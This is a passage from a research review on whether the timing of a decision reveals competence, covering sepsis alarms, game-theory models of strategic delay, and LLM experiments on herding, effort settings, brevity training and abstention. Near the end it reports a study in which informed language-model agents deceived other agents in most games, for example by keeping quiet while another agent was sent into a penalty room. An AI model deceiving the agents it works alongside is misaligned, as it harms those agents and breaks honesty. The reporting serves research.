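Cohn and Juergens doubt that fear explains much of the copying. In their data, inexperienced analysts moved towards other people's forecasts about as much as experienced ones did. How much analysts copied also did not predict whether they earned an All-Star ranking, moved to a more prestigious firm or left the profession. Cohn and Juergens concede that experience is a debatable measure of how worried someone is. Their result could be right even if Clement and Tse's is too, since an analyst with no news to report can also make a forecast close to the consensus.

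### Does the alarm lead the doctor?

The problem of shared news is more serious for an AI system that has access to other people's decisions. Hospitals use such systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment saves lives. The best-known comes from Epic Systems, which makes medical records software. Its first version scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, using data that included doctors' orders for antibiotics.

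A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics hours before the patient meets the formal criteria for it. If a model's sepsis score rises after the order but before the patient meets the criteria, the model appears to have predicted sepsis, even though the doctor suspected it first.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using records of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated how well each patient's highest score separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. They did this three times, using less of the record each time. The last calculation stopped at the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood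 of very ill patients.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the doctors acted, the model did no better than chance. Only 5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. This was not visible in the middle row, which is the usual way to evaluate such a model. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, the first order came before the patient met the criteria, so the model had time to use that order in its predictions.

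Part of the drop could be due to having less data, since fewer test results are available early in a stay. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, personal details and past visits but no doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the criteria to the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model lost 0.09 without using any orders, so the Epic model's reliance on orders probably accounts for the other 0.06 or so of its 0.15 drop.

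Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, directly measured the warning time that the same version of the model gave in two emergency departments. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, the median was zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, the alarm caught 14.7% of sepsis cases.

Models can predict patients' outcomes fairly well from what doctors order, even without the test results. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using personal and admission details and what the hospital charged for on the first day. The charges showed which tests doctors had ordered but not the results. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. For predicting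 stays of a week or more, the figures were 0.82 and 0.86.

The two sets of models used data from different hospitals and patients, so the gap between them is only approximate. The comparison also does not show that the model with full records was copying the doctors. But a model given little more than the doctors' actions can score nearly as high, so a high AUROC alone cannot show that a model has detected anything the doctors missed.

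Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also cite a study of blood tests in which the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to survive three years than patients whose counts were normal but came from tests at unusual hours. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is usually worried about the patient.

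### A newer alarm, and a harder test

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Depending on the health system, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the doctors' first order. By this test, the new version can distinguish patients who develop sepsis from those who don't before their doctors have visibly begun to suspect it, which the old version failed to do at Michigan.

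When the alarm was right, it came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors acted. This is not comparable with the zero minutes for the older version, because Wong and colleagues counted only alarms that came before the event, so late ones could not lower the median.

As with influential analysts, the model may have caused a suspicion that it seemed to predict. Its alarms were live, so one might have led a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, both of which the study's definition of sepsis requires. Wong and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain much, since the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old one.

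*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by hiding the second version's scores from doctors, so the scores could not have influenced anyone. The model scored patients on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and nearby, with an AUROC of 0.89 on the definition of sepsis used to train it. The AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues discarded all scores after the first blood culture or antibiotic order.

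That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the original calculation had already left out everything after the first culture or antibiotic order, which is when sepsis begins under this definition. A stricter check discarded scores from after the first lactate test, and the AUROC fell to 0.75. But a measure of how often the alarms were right, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The group of patients being compared had probably changed too, so losing the doctors' clues may not explain the whole drop in AUROC.

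Better evidence comes from a definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, which dates onset from abnormal vital signs and failing organs rather than from an order. On that definition the AUROC was 0.94, and it fell only slightly when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores made after the first culture or antibiotic order. The newer model therefore seems to detect something before the doctors act, though how much depends on which of their actions counts as the first sign of suspicion.

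The lead is also less useful at the bedside than these figures suggest. A patient may receive hundreds of scores, and most evaluations use only the highest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. A doctor has only the current score and cannot know whether it will be the highest.

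## Strategic delay: when the better informed go first and when they wait

*Strategic delay* means waiting to learn from others' choices or to hide one's own information. For example, a stock analyst who publishes second may be copying the first, which can be sensible. Strategic delay can lead the better informed to act first or last, depending on how much is lost by waiting and what the others can see.

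In the simplest case, the better informed go first. For example, two agents must each pick one of two options. A right choice earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each round of waiting multiplies the payoff by 0.9. One agent is right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

The strong agent expects a payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it chooses now. Seeing the weak agent's choice would not help it, because evidence that is right 60% of the time should never overturn evidence that is right 90% of the time, so waiting a round would just cut its payoff to 0.72. The weak agent expects 0.2 if it chooses now, or 0.72 if it waits and copies. The strong agent therefore goes first and the weak one follows, so an observer can tell from the order which agent is stronger.

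This works even if neither agent knows whether the other is strong or weak. Suppose each thinks the two are equally likely. A weak agent that waits gets 0.72 if the other is strong and at least 0.18 if the other also waits, since it can still act on its own evidence. It therefore averages at least 0.45 by waiting, compared with 0.2 by choosing immediately. Waiting remains better for a weak agent unless the chance of meeting a strong one is below about 4%.

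If choosing in the first round also earns a bonus of 0.6, the weak agent gets 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 by rushing, which beats the 0.72 it gets by waiting. Both agents then choose in the first round, so the order of their choices doesn't show which is better informed. Any bonus above 0.52 has this effect. With the bonus at 0.6, a fine of more than 0.2 for a wrong choice in the first round would restore the order, because the weak agent would pay it four times as often as the strong one, which again satisfies Spence's condition.

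### When nobody chooses the order

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices regardless of what they know themselves. Economists first studied cascades in groups whose members chose in a fixed order. In the lecture slides *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision*, Nica (2011) credits the theory to two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

Suppose each agent has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and agents who are torn follow their own hint. If the first two agree, everyone after them copies. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the crowd ends up on the wrong option is

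0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 15.5%

Adding a thousand more agents would not lower this figure, although pooling a thousand hints would make the answer almost certain. An agent's place in line is not evidence of its competence here, because the agent did not choose it.

### Equal knowledge, different timing

The order in which agents act is not necessarily informative, even when they choose their own timing. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) modeled players who may each get an opportunity to invest. Opportunities are more common when returns are high, so getting one is a good sign. But players can't see that someone else has an opportunity until that person invests.

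Suppose two firms are each looking for an opportunity to invest in a project that earns 1 in good conditions and loses 1.5 in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and each firm finds an opportunity 70% of the time in good conditions and 30% of the time in bad. A firm that finds one is 70% sure that conditions are good, so investing now is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 on average.

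If the other firm always invested at once when it could, waiting would be better. The first firm could then invest only if the other had, which is worth 0.49 × 1 − 0.09 × 1.5 = 0.355, or 0.32 after a round's delay. But if both firms wait, neither learns anything. In the game's *equilibrium*, where no firm can do better by changing only its own strategy, each firm with an opportunity invests at once with a probability of 78%, which makes investing at once and waiting equally good.

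The firm that goes first therefore knows exactly as much as the one that waits, and only chance determines which goes first. The option to wait also doesn't raise either firm's expected payoff, which is still 0.25. When both have an opportunity, there is a 5% chance that both wait, each treat the other's inaction as bad news, and never invest.

Chamley and Gale also found that once a group is large enough, adding players increases only the number who delay. The proportion who invest early then falls, even though nobody knows any less. When the time between rounds is very short, the game ends almost immediately in a form of herding, and investment collapses.

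### Strong evidence first

The order in which agents act is more informative when some have stronger evidence than others. Gul and Lundholm (1995) showed in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions* that the agent with the most extreme information acts first under many kinds of penalty for waiting. Delay is also informative in their model, because an agent that has not yet acted probably has no extreme information.

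*Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games* (Ivanov, Levin and Peck, 2012) describes an experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues that follows this logic. Two people each got a whole number from −4 to 4 and guessed whether the sum of the two numbers was above or below zero. In theory, people with 4 or −4 should guess in the first round, because no partner's number can outweigh theirs. If neither guesses, each knows the other's number is between −3 and 3, so a person with a 3 can safely guess in the second round, and people with smaller numbers can follow in later rounds. Real players were less patient, and those with a 3 commonly guessed in the first round too.

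A person who receives a 4 is no more able than one who receives a 1, so an early guess here shows strong evidence about one sum, not competence. Over many questions, though, an agent that often has strong evidence will often go first, so its average place in the order can reveal competence.

Gul and Lundholm also found that decisions cluster in time and look like a cascade, even though the agents use their information efficiently. A burst of similar answers therefore does not prove copying.

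In Zhang (1997), *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, agents differ in how accurate their information is, and each knows only its own accuracy. This model comes closest to making timing a direct measure of competence. As Nica explains, the agent with the most accurate information has the least to learn from others, so it waits the least. Once it moves, the rest infer that it was the best informed and copy it. Moving first is therefore strong evidence that an agent is well informed, but the timing of later moves is nearly useless as evidence, because the followers all move together regardless of how accurate their own information is.

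Zhang's equilibrium relied on a cascade after the first move, but Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, showed that one occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. The corrected equilibrium still includes strategic delay. Without a cascade, later choices can depend on what later agents know, so an observer should not dismiss them as copies.

### Letting someone else take the risk

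Zhang's agents learn from each other's choices. In *Who goes first?*, Wagner (2018) studied agents who also see how the first choice turns out. The poorly informed can then be the ones who go first. Wagner's example is Werner Forssmann, a German doctor who in 1929 pushed a thin tube along a vein into his own heart. Many people believed this would be fatal. When Forssmann survived, other doctors learned, without taking the risk themselves, that the procedure was safe.

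Suppose a project either earns 1 or loses 1, and the first agent to invest reveals which. One agent is 90% sure of success and the other is 60% sure, so investing now is worth 0.8 to the more confident agent and 0.2 to the less confident one. An agent that waits for the other to invest can avoid a loss. But the more confident agent has only a 10% chance of a loss to avoid, and every delay postpones a large expected gain, so it will wait only if the other agent is likely to invest soon.

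If r is the rate at which delay reduces the value of a payoff, an agent is willing to wait when the other acts at a rate of

r × (value of investing now) / (chance of a loss)

The hesitant agent must act at a rate of 8r to keep the confident one waiting, while the confident agent needs a rate of only 0.5r to keep the hesitant one waiting. In this simplified case, the hesitant agent, which knows less, is therefore 16 times as likely to act in any short period.

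Wagner found that this can reinforce itself when one agent is much better informed than the others. The poorly informed agent acts at a higher rate, so its inaction reveals more to the others, and it stays worse informed. Eventually it is certain to invest if nobody else has, even if the project is bad, while the better informed become less and less likely to go first. When information is spread more evenly, everyone gradually becomes pessimistic and too few invest.

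### Hiding from imitators

A well-informed agent may also wait so that nobody can copy it. *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry* (Rasmusen and Yoon, 2010) models two firms that each enter one of two markets. Suppose the big market is worth 10 and the small one 3 to a firm alone in it, and that if both firms enter the same market, each gets 60% of its value. One firm has a signal that identifies the big market with probability p. The other has no signal but knows p.

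If y is the value of the big market, x the value of the small one and a the fraction each firm gets when they share, the two firms' behaviour changes when p reaches

(y − ax) / ((y − x)(1 + a))

which is 0.73 in this example. Below that, a firm that sees its rival's choice prefers the other market, because sharing a market that might be the small one is too risky. With p at 0.6, the informed firm expects 7.2 if it leads and 6.5 if it follows. The uninformed firm expects 6.5 if it leads and 5.8 if it follows. Both would rather lead, so either could end up going first.

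When p is 0.9, the uninformed firm has an expected payoff of 5.6 from copying its rival and 4.6 from guessing. The informed firm expects 5.6 if its rival can copy its choice and 7.4 if its rival can't, so it waits to avoid being copied. Because the uninformed firm is also waiting, for a chance to copy, both enter at the last moment, and the order of entry doesn't show which firm is informed.

Better information can therefore make a firm worse off. With a signal that is right 73% of the time, just below the dividing line, the informed firm expects 8.1 if it leads. With perfect information it expects only 8.0, because it has to hide its choice and might still end up in the same market as its rival. Rasmusen and Yoon point out that a firm may choose to know less for this reason.

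### Fast and wrong, or slow and right

The same agents with the same evidence can also settle into quite different patterns. *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing* (Hauser, Murto and Välimäki, 2023) models a large group of agents who each choose between two options and decide when to act. Each agent has one imperfect private signal, and nobody gains or loses directly from what the others do.

In one equilibrium, called the rush equilibrium, the agent with the strongest evidence decides first and everyone else copies immediately. If the strongest evidence is right 80% of the time, the whole group is right 80% of the time. In another equilibrium, agents with the strongest evidence act one by one at random moments, while those with weaker evidence wait. In a very large group, nearly everyone eventually makes the right choice, but this may take a long time.

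How long depends on how good the strongest evidence is. If the options start out equally likely, and g is the probability that the strongest evidence is right, the truth emerges at a rate of

rg / (1 − g)²

where r is again the rate at which delay reduces payoffs. With r at 5% a year, this takes an average of one year if g is 0.8 and more than five years if g is 0.6. Within this equilibrium, a faster group has better evidence. But a group in the rush equilibrium is faster still and less likely to be right, so an observer needs to know which equilibrium the group is in before comparing its speed with another's.

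### Experts, quacks and reputation

The agents discussed so far wanted to make the right choice. An agent may care more about seeming competent, which gives incompetent agents a reason to imitate the timing of competent ones. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, modelled an analyst who is either an expert or a quack and may make one prediction about a future event. An expert may learn the outcome in advance and, if so, predicts it immediately. A quack learns nothing but can guess. The analyst's reputation is the probability an observer assigns to the analyst being an expert.

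In a two-period version, suppose half of all analysts are experts, and an expert who does not yet know the outcome has a 50% chance of learning it in each period. Suppose also that the reward for a reputation is the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert, so that the best reputations pay disproportionately well. The model's equations then give the following results:

| Period | Experts who predict | Quacks who predict | Reputation after a prediction | Reputation after silence | Reputation if the prediction proves right |
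|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 49% | 51% | 66% |
| 2 | 50% | 59% | 47% | 56% | 64% |

(The second row covers analysts who said nothing in the first period. A wrong prediction reduces an analyst's reputation to zero in either period, because experts predict only when they know.)

Quacks predict slightly more often than experts, so making any prediction, even an early one, is weak evidence against competence until the outcome is known. An early prediction is still more believable than a late one, because quacks make a larger share of the late ones. An early prediction that proves right is the strongest evidence of competence. An observer who records only the timing loses most of this information.

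The pattern depends on the large rewards for top reputations, because otherwise a quack would not risk a guess. Smirnov and Starkov show that without those rewards, all predictions come at a single date, so timing cannot distinguish quacks from competent analysts. They also note that studies of stock analysts, including the one by Cooper and colleagues, found earlier forecasts more informative. Their model produces this result with only one analyst, so it does not require herding, the usual explanation.

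*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models someone who wants to look good by a deadline and decides when to release information about themselves. Early release makes the information more credible because others have more time to examine it, and those with something to hide release it later. The paper found support for the model in the timing of US presidential scandals and of companies' initial public offerings.

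### What people do in the laboratory

Ivanov and colleagues tested strategic delay with 270 students at Ohio State University. An investment returned 0 or 10 with equal probability, and each student had a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Investing cost 3.5 or 6.5. In each round, students saw how many others had already invested and could then invest or wait, but each round of waiting cut the profit by 10%. The table shows the share who invested in the first round when everyone in the group had the same cost.

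| Hint and cost | Expected profit now | Two players: theory | Two players: actual | Ten players: theory | Ten players: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, high | −3.5 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Bad, low | −0.5 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 15% |
| Good, high | 0.5 | 49% | 38% | 7% | 39% |
| Good, low | 3.5 | 100% | 78% | 75% | 79% |

Early investment was good evidence of a good hint. In the two-player game with low costs, students with good hints were about six times as likely to invest at once as those with bad hints. Someone who saw an early investment could be 86% sure that the investor's hint was good, whereas in theory they could have been certain.

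The students largely ignored the subtler reasons for waiting. Those with a good hint and a high cost should have waited much more often when they had nine other players to learn from instead of one, but they invested early just as often. They also learned too little from others. In the ten-player game, a student of this type who had waited should have invested after seeing two others do so, but the average student reached a 50% chance of investing only after between five and six others had invested.

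Costs also affected timing. In two-player groups where costs varied between players, students with a good hint invested at once 77% of the time if their cost was low and 35% if it was high. The hints were equally accurate, so an observer who assumed that early investors were better informed would often have mistaken a lower cost for better information.

In *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, Çelen and Hyndman (2012) had pairs of people choose between a safe option and an irreversible risky one. People waited to learn from each other, especially when their own information gave little support to the risky option. But attitudes to risk were also an important factor in when they acted, so a hesitant person may have been cautious rather than ill informed.

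Going first can be more attractive if it encourages others to follow. *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information* (Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman, 2014) models investors who do better when their partner invests too. An investor who is confident enough about the economy invests without delay, which can persuade a more doubtful partner to join in. The early move gives the partner information about the economy and removes doubt about what the first investor will do. In the experiments, as the 2011 version of the paper reports, the information about the economy influenced people more than the removal of doubt. People also earned significantly more when they could choose their timing than when they had to act simultaneously.

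### Language models in a crowd

Groups of language-model agents can also form cascades. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 168,480 agents, built from 13 models, the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents worked independently. The others acted in sequence, in separate groups of 720, and saw how many recommendations each song had already received. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs were also listed first.

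The early agents had a lasting influence. For all 13 models, when the list was in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The same was true for 12 models when only the numbers were visible. The first 30 agents had no more information than the rest, since all the agents in a group ran on the same model and none chose its place in the sequence.

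Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which people chose songs to download. They used a standard measure of the distance between two sets of popularity figures. When only the numbers were visible, the average group of agents strayed nine times as far from independent judgment as people did. When the list was also in order of popularity, it strayed four times as far. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices agreed better with independent judgment than earlier ones had. The language models showed no consistent improvement.

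The people in the earlier experiment listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked, so the comparison is rough. More capable models also strayed less. GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was in order of popularity, and the strongest current models may do better. But being less prone to herding did not guarantee that a group would correct its mistakes.

The number of earlier choices can matter as well as the proportion. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents on a simulated social network decided whether to share a post. They almost never shared it after seeing 2 of their 10 contacts do so, but they shared it far more often after seeing 20 of 100 do so. If most of those 20 had copied the first two, their shares would add little evidence about whether the post deserved sharing.

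### Can a language model learn from a queue?

To benefit from other agents' choices, an agent must work out what those choices reveal. Kremer and Debo (2016) tested this in an experiment with a queue. Four customers take turns deciding whether to buy a product that is worth $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability. Delivery takes one week, plus one more for each earlier buyer, and each week costs the buyer $1. In one version, each customer has a 50% chance of learning the product's value before deciding, and in the other, nobody learns it.

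The second customer doesn't know the product's value. If the first customer didn't know it either, the product is worth $1.75 on average whatever the first customer did, so the second should buy if delivery takes one week, which costs $1 in waiting, but not if it takes two, which costs $2. Now suppose the first customer had a 50% chance of knowing the value, and would otherwise have bought half the time. If the first customer didn't buy, there is only a 25% chance that the product is good, so it is worth $0.88 on average, less than the $1 cost of waiting. If the first customer did buy, the chance is 75% and the product is worth $2.63 on average, more than the $2 cost. The second customer should therefore buy only when there is a queue, the opposite of the first case.

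People reason partly in this way. When some customers knew the product's value, uninformed customers were less willing to buy if there was no queue, and a long wait put them off less. Two later replications found the same. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) gave the task to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. None reproduced the human pattern when given instructions like those the human participants received. GPT-4o calculated the product's average value, subtracted the cost of waiting and bought only when delivery took one week, whether or not other customers might know more.

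All four models reproduced the pattern when the researchers described both versions of the experiment and told them to consider "what the observable cue suggests". GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the description. The models could therefore make the inference, but not reliably without help.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran the same experiment on 11 models with no special reasoning mode, and none reproduced both halves of the human pattern. With no queue, GPT-4's purchase rate fell from 100% to 12% when some customers knew the value, but it did not treat a long queue as good news. DeepSeek-V3 made the opposite mistake. With no queue, it bought nearly every time, whether or not anyone knew the value, but when delivery took three weeks, its purchase rate rose from 1% to 89% once some customers knew the value.

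Some models also made the queue less informative. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small model, made the sensible choice only 39% of the time when it knew what the product was worth. Even a perfect reasoner further back could have learned little from such a queue, because an informed agent's choices help others only if they reflect what it knows.

In these experiments, the researchers fixed the order, but in *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) let language models act in real time. Four agents each chose one of four rooms, and only one of them knew which room carried a penalty. Each of the other rooms was worth more to an agent that had it to itself. The game did not pause while a model was thinking, so slower models had fewer turns and sent fewer messages. The speed of the model and its server therefore partly determined which agent committed first.

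The informed agents often hid what they knew, much as Rasmusen and Yoon's informed firm does. They behaved deceptively in 73% of games by the researchers' definition, which includes keeping quiet. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent another agent into the bad room. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was bad. An informed agent's silence is harder to mistake for ignorance when the others know that one of them is informed.

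A test of Zhang's prediction would have to give language models evidence of varying accuracy and then penalize them for waiting, and none of these experiments did both.

### When early means informed

| Situation | What an early choice suggests | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is costly, and agents with less accurate information can learn from others' choices | The agent is well informed | Zhang |
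| All agents are equally able, but some have stronger evidence on this question | Strong evidence on this question only | Gul and Lundholm |
| Everyone able to act has the same information | Nothing about who knows more | Chamley and Gale |
| The first agent's result becomes public, and one agent knows much more than another | The agent may be poorly informed | Wagner |
| Rivals can copy, and the informed agent's signal is very accurate | Probably not the informed agent, which prefers to wait | Rasmusen and Yoon |
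| Top reputations pay disproportionately well | Little until the outcome is known, then competence if the prediction was right | Smirnov and Starkov |
| Costs or attitudes to risk differ between agents | Possibly low costs or boldness instead of knowledge | Ivanov and colleagues; Çelen and Hyndman |
| A large bonus rewards speed, with no fine for mistakes | Nothing, because everyone rushes | The two-agent game with a bonus |
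| Someone else sets the order | Nothing about competence, though early choices may sway the rest | Hashemi and colleagues |

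## When timing is trained, set or watched

In most of those games, each agent chose when to act. For an AI system, several parties share that choice. Users pick an effort setting, developers train models to write more or less, hosts can alter a model's activations, and interface designers decide when text appears. Each can change how soon an answer comes, or whether it comes at all, without teaching the model anything. If the change barely reduces accuracy, a weak system can copy a strong one's timing, and timing is no longer a reliable signal of competence.

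### Effort settings and token budgets

Many reasoning models let the user or application developer set how much they reason, either as a level, such as low, medium or high, or as a number of tokens. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested two GPT-OSS models at three levels on six kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic and syllogisms. On arithmetic, reasoning traces were about as long on high as on low. Trace length changed more on tasks that needed longer traces, but even there the setting affected it far less than the task did, and accuracy hardly changed. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how long a trace can be, while training determines how much of that allowance the model uses.

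They also found that trace length matched human response times equally well at every level. This is weak evidence because the setting barely changed the traces. It cannot show that the match would survive a substantial change. Hu and Wang make the same point about failed manipulations when they explain their method.

The setting had much larger effects on factual recall. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models questions to answer from memory and told most of them to answer only when sure. On one test, raising the effort of GPT-OSS-20B made its reasoning more than eight times as long and increased its rate of wrong answers by 25 percentage points. Of the new errors, 95% were on questions the model had declined to answer at the lower setting. For o4-mini, a similar increase in tokens left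 accuracy almost unchanged.

Grok-3 mini, by contrast, made fewer errors at higher effort. But in 93% of the cases on that test where an error disappeared, the model had abstained rather than found the right answer. For questions of this kind, then, the effort setting mostly changes whether the model answers. Longer reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, but Zhao and colleagues found that it can make the model more confident. In one trace, GPT-OSS-20B wrote "maybe in 2005", invented some details, and then became fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong.

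Very tight budgets reduce accuracy. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 percentage points on the same test when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they often could not finish reasoning in 256. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

A larger reasoning budget can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable, and so mislead someone who trusts it more because the model thought for longer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence in climate statements with the confidence experts had assigned to them. The model was overconfident by 6 percentage points with no reasoning and by 21.3 points with a budget of 384 tokens.

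### Training a model to be brief

A developer can make a model write less by rewarding short traces during training. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, had a model attempt each mathematics problem eight times and used the length of its shortest right attempt as a target. (If every attempt was wrong, the target was their average length.) Each attempt then earned

reward = α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β × |length − target|

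In the main version, α was 2 and β was 0.001, so an answer lost one point for every 1,000 tokens between its length and the target. Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens. A right answer of that length scores 2, and a wrong one scores 0. A right answer of 5,000 tokens scores 2 − 3 = −1, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens.

Despite this, accuracy mostly held up. These are some of the results for the larger of their two models, which has 7 billion parameters:

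| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11,382 | 5,288 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 5,034 | 1,341 | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 3,442 | 980 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 2,126 | 535 | 68.3% | 63.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 3,841 | 1,318 | 85.4% | 79.9% |

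On mathematics tests like the training problems, response length fell by 62% on average and accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points. On other kinds of test, length fell by as much and accuracy fell by about half a point, with larger losses on BIG-Bench Hard and HumanEval. The gain on AIME is less impressive than it looks, because the test had only 30 problems with one attempt at each, and the number right rose from 11 to 16.

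The reward needs to be designed carefully. When Yi and colleagues removed the points for correctness and used the shortest attempt as the target, whether or not it was right, training collapsed within 100 steps.

Before the training, length had been a strong clue to mistakes. The researchers generated ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger one. Most studies of trace length lack this direct comparison. Runaway text may explain part of the difference. In one trace in the paper, the smaller model ends in a jumble of repeated "Wait"s.

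They did not repeat the comparison after training, but the gap must have shrunk on at least one test. On Minerva, the trained model got more than half the problems wrong and wrote only 1,341 tokens on average, so its wrong answers cannot have averaged 5,900 tokens more than its right ones. Length may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a user would have to find a new cutoff.

A short trace may also mean something different once a model has been trained to keep its traces short, because length is then no longer just a by-product of the model's work. Yi and colleagues had another language model classify the text of the traces and found that the share spent on checking and correcting earlier steps fell by 14.1 percentage points after training. The traces therefore became shorter partly because the model checked its work less.

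### Moving the point at which a model declines

Training on a single arithmetic problem can change how often a model abstains. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the rate before that. They told a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. They then trained the original, without that instruction, to match the copy's probabilities for each next token. The training took ten rounds of 32 attempts at the payphone question.

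On a test of 744 questions, the share of unanswerable questions the model handled correctly rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it declined to answer 3.2% of them, up from none. The test included history and graduate-level science, so the effect extended well beyond questions about payphones.

After the training, only 4.5% of the traces that identified a problem with the question still ended in an unsupported answer, down from 42.7% in the original model. The model had apparently not become better at detecting missing information, since a probe of its activations could tell answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after, with average AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955.

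The choice of example matters more than the headline result suggests. Training had no benefit when Li and Gu put the missing price back into the payphone question. Two other unanswerable problems, chosen because the instruction hardly changed the model's behaviour on them, also produced almost no gain. Results for the smallest model they tried peaked after four rounds and then got worse.

Someone who can alter a model's activations while it runs can change its behavior without training it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, steered models by adding the difference between their activations on unanswerable and answerable questions, keeping only the part that three sets of questions shared. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so developers, hosts and anyone who runs an openly available model can do it,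 but ordinary chatbot users can't.

The researchers tested steering on answerable questions on which three models had not abstained. Steering made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of these questions, depending on the model and the test. Adding a random change of the same size made them abstain on at most 13%. When the researchers subtracted the shared difference instead, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions they had previously declined.

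Steering made the models abstain even from small talk, raising abstention on 50 conversational openers from 8–14% to 64–90%. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", one model replied that there was no prior conversation or context. Lim and colleagues did not check whether the models' original answers to the test questions were right, so the study doesn't show how many good answers the steering suppressed. They also counted a reply as an abstention if it rejected the question but answered anyway, and one of the three models often replied this way.

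### Delays with no work behind them

An interface designer can change the timing of answers without involving the model. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which the screen showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds while the model did no additional reasoning. The researchers hoped this would help people who trusted the system too little. Such a delay doesn't change the model's accuracy, and it is as easy to add to a weak system as to a strong one.

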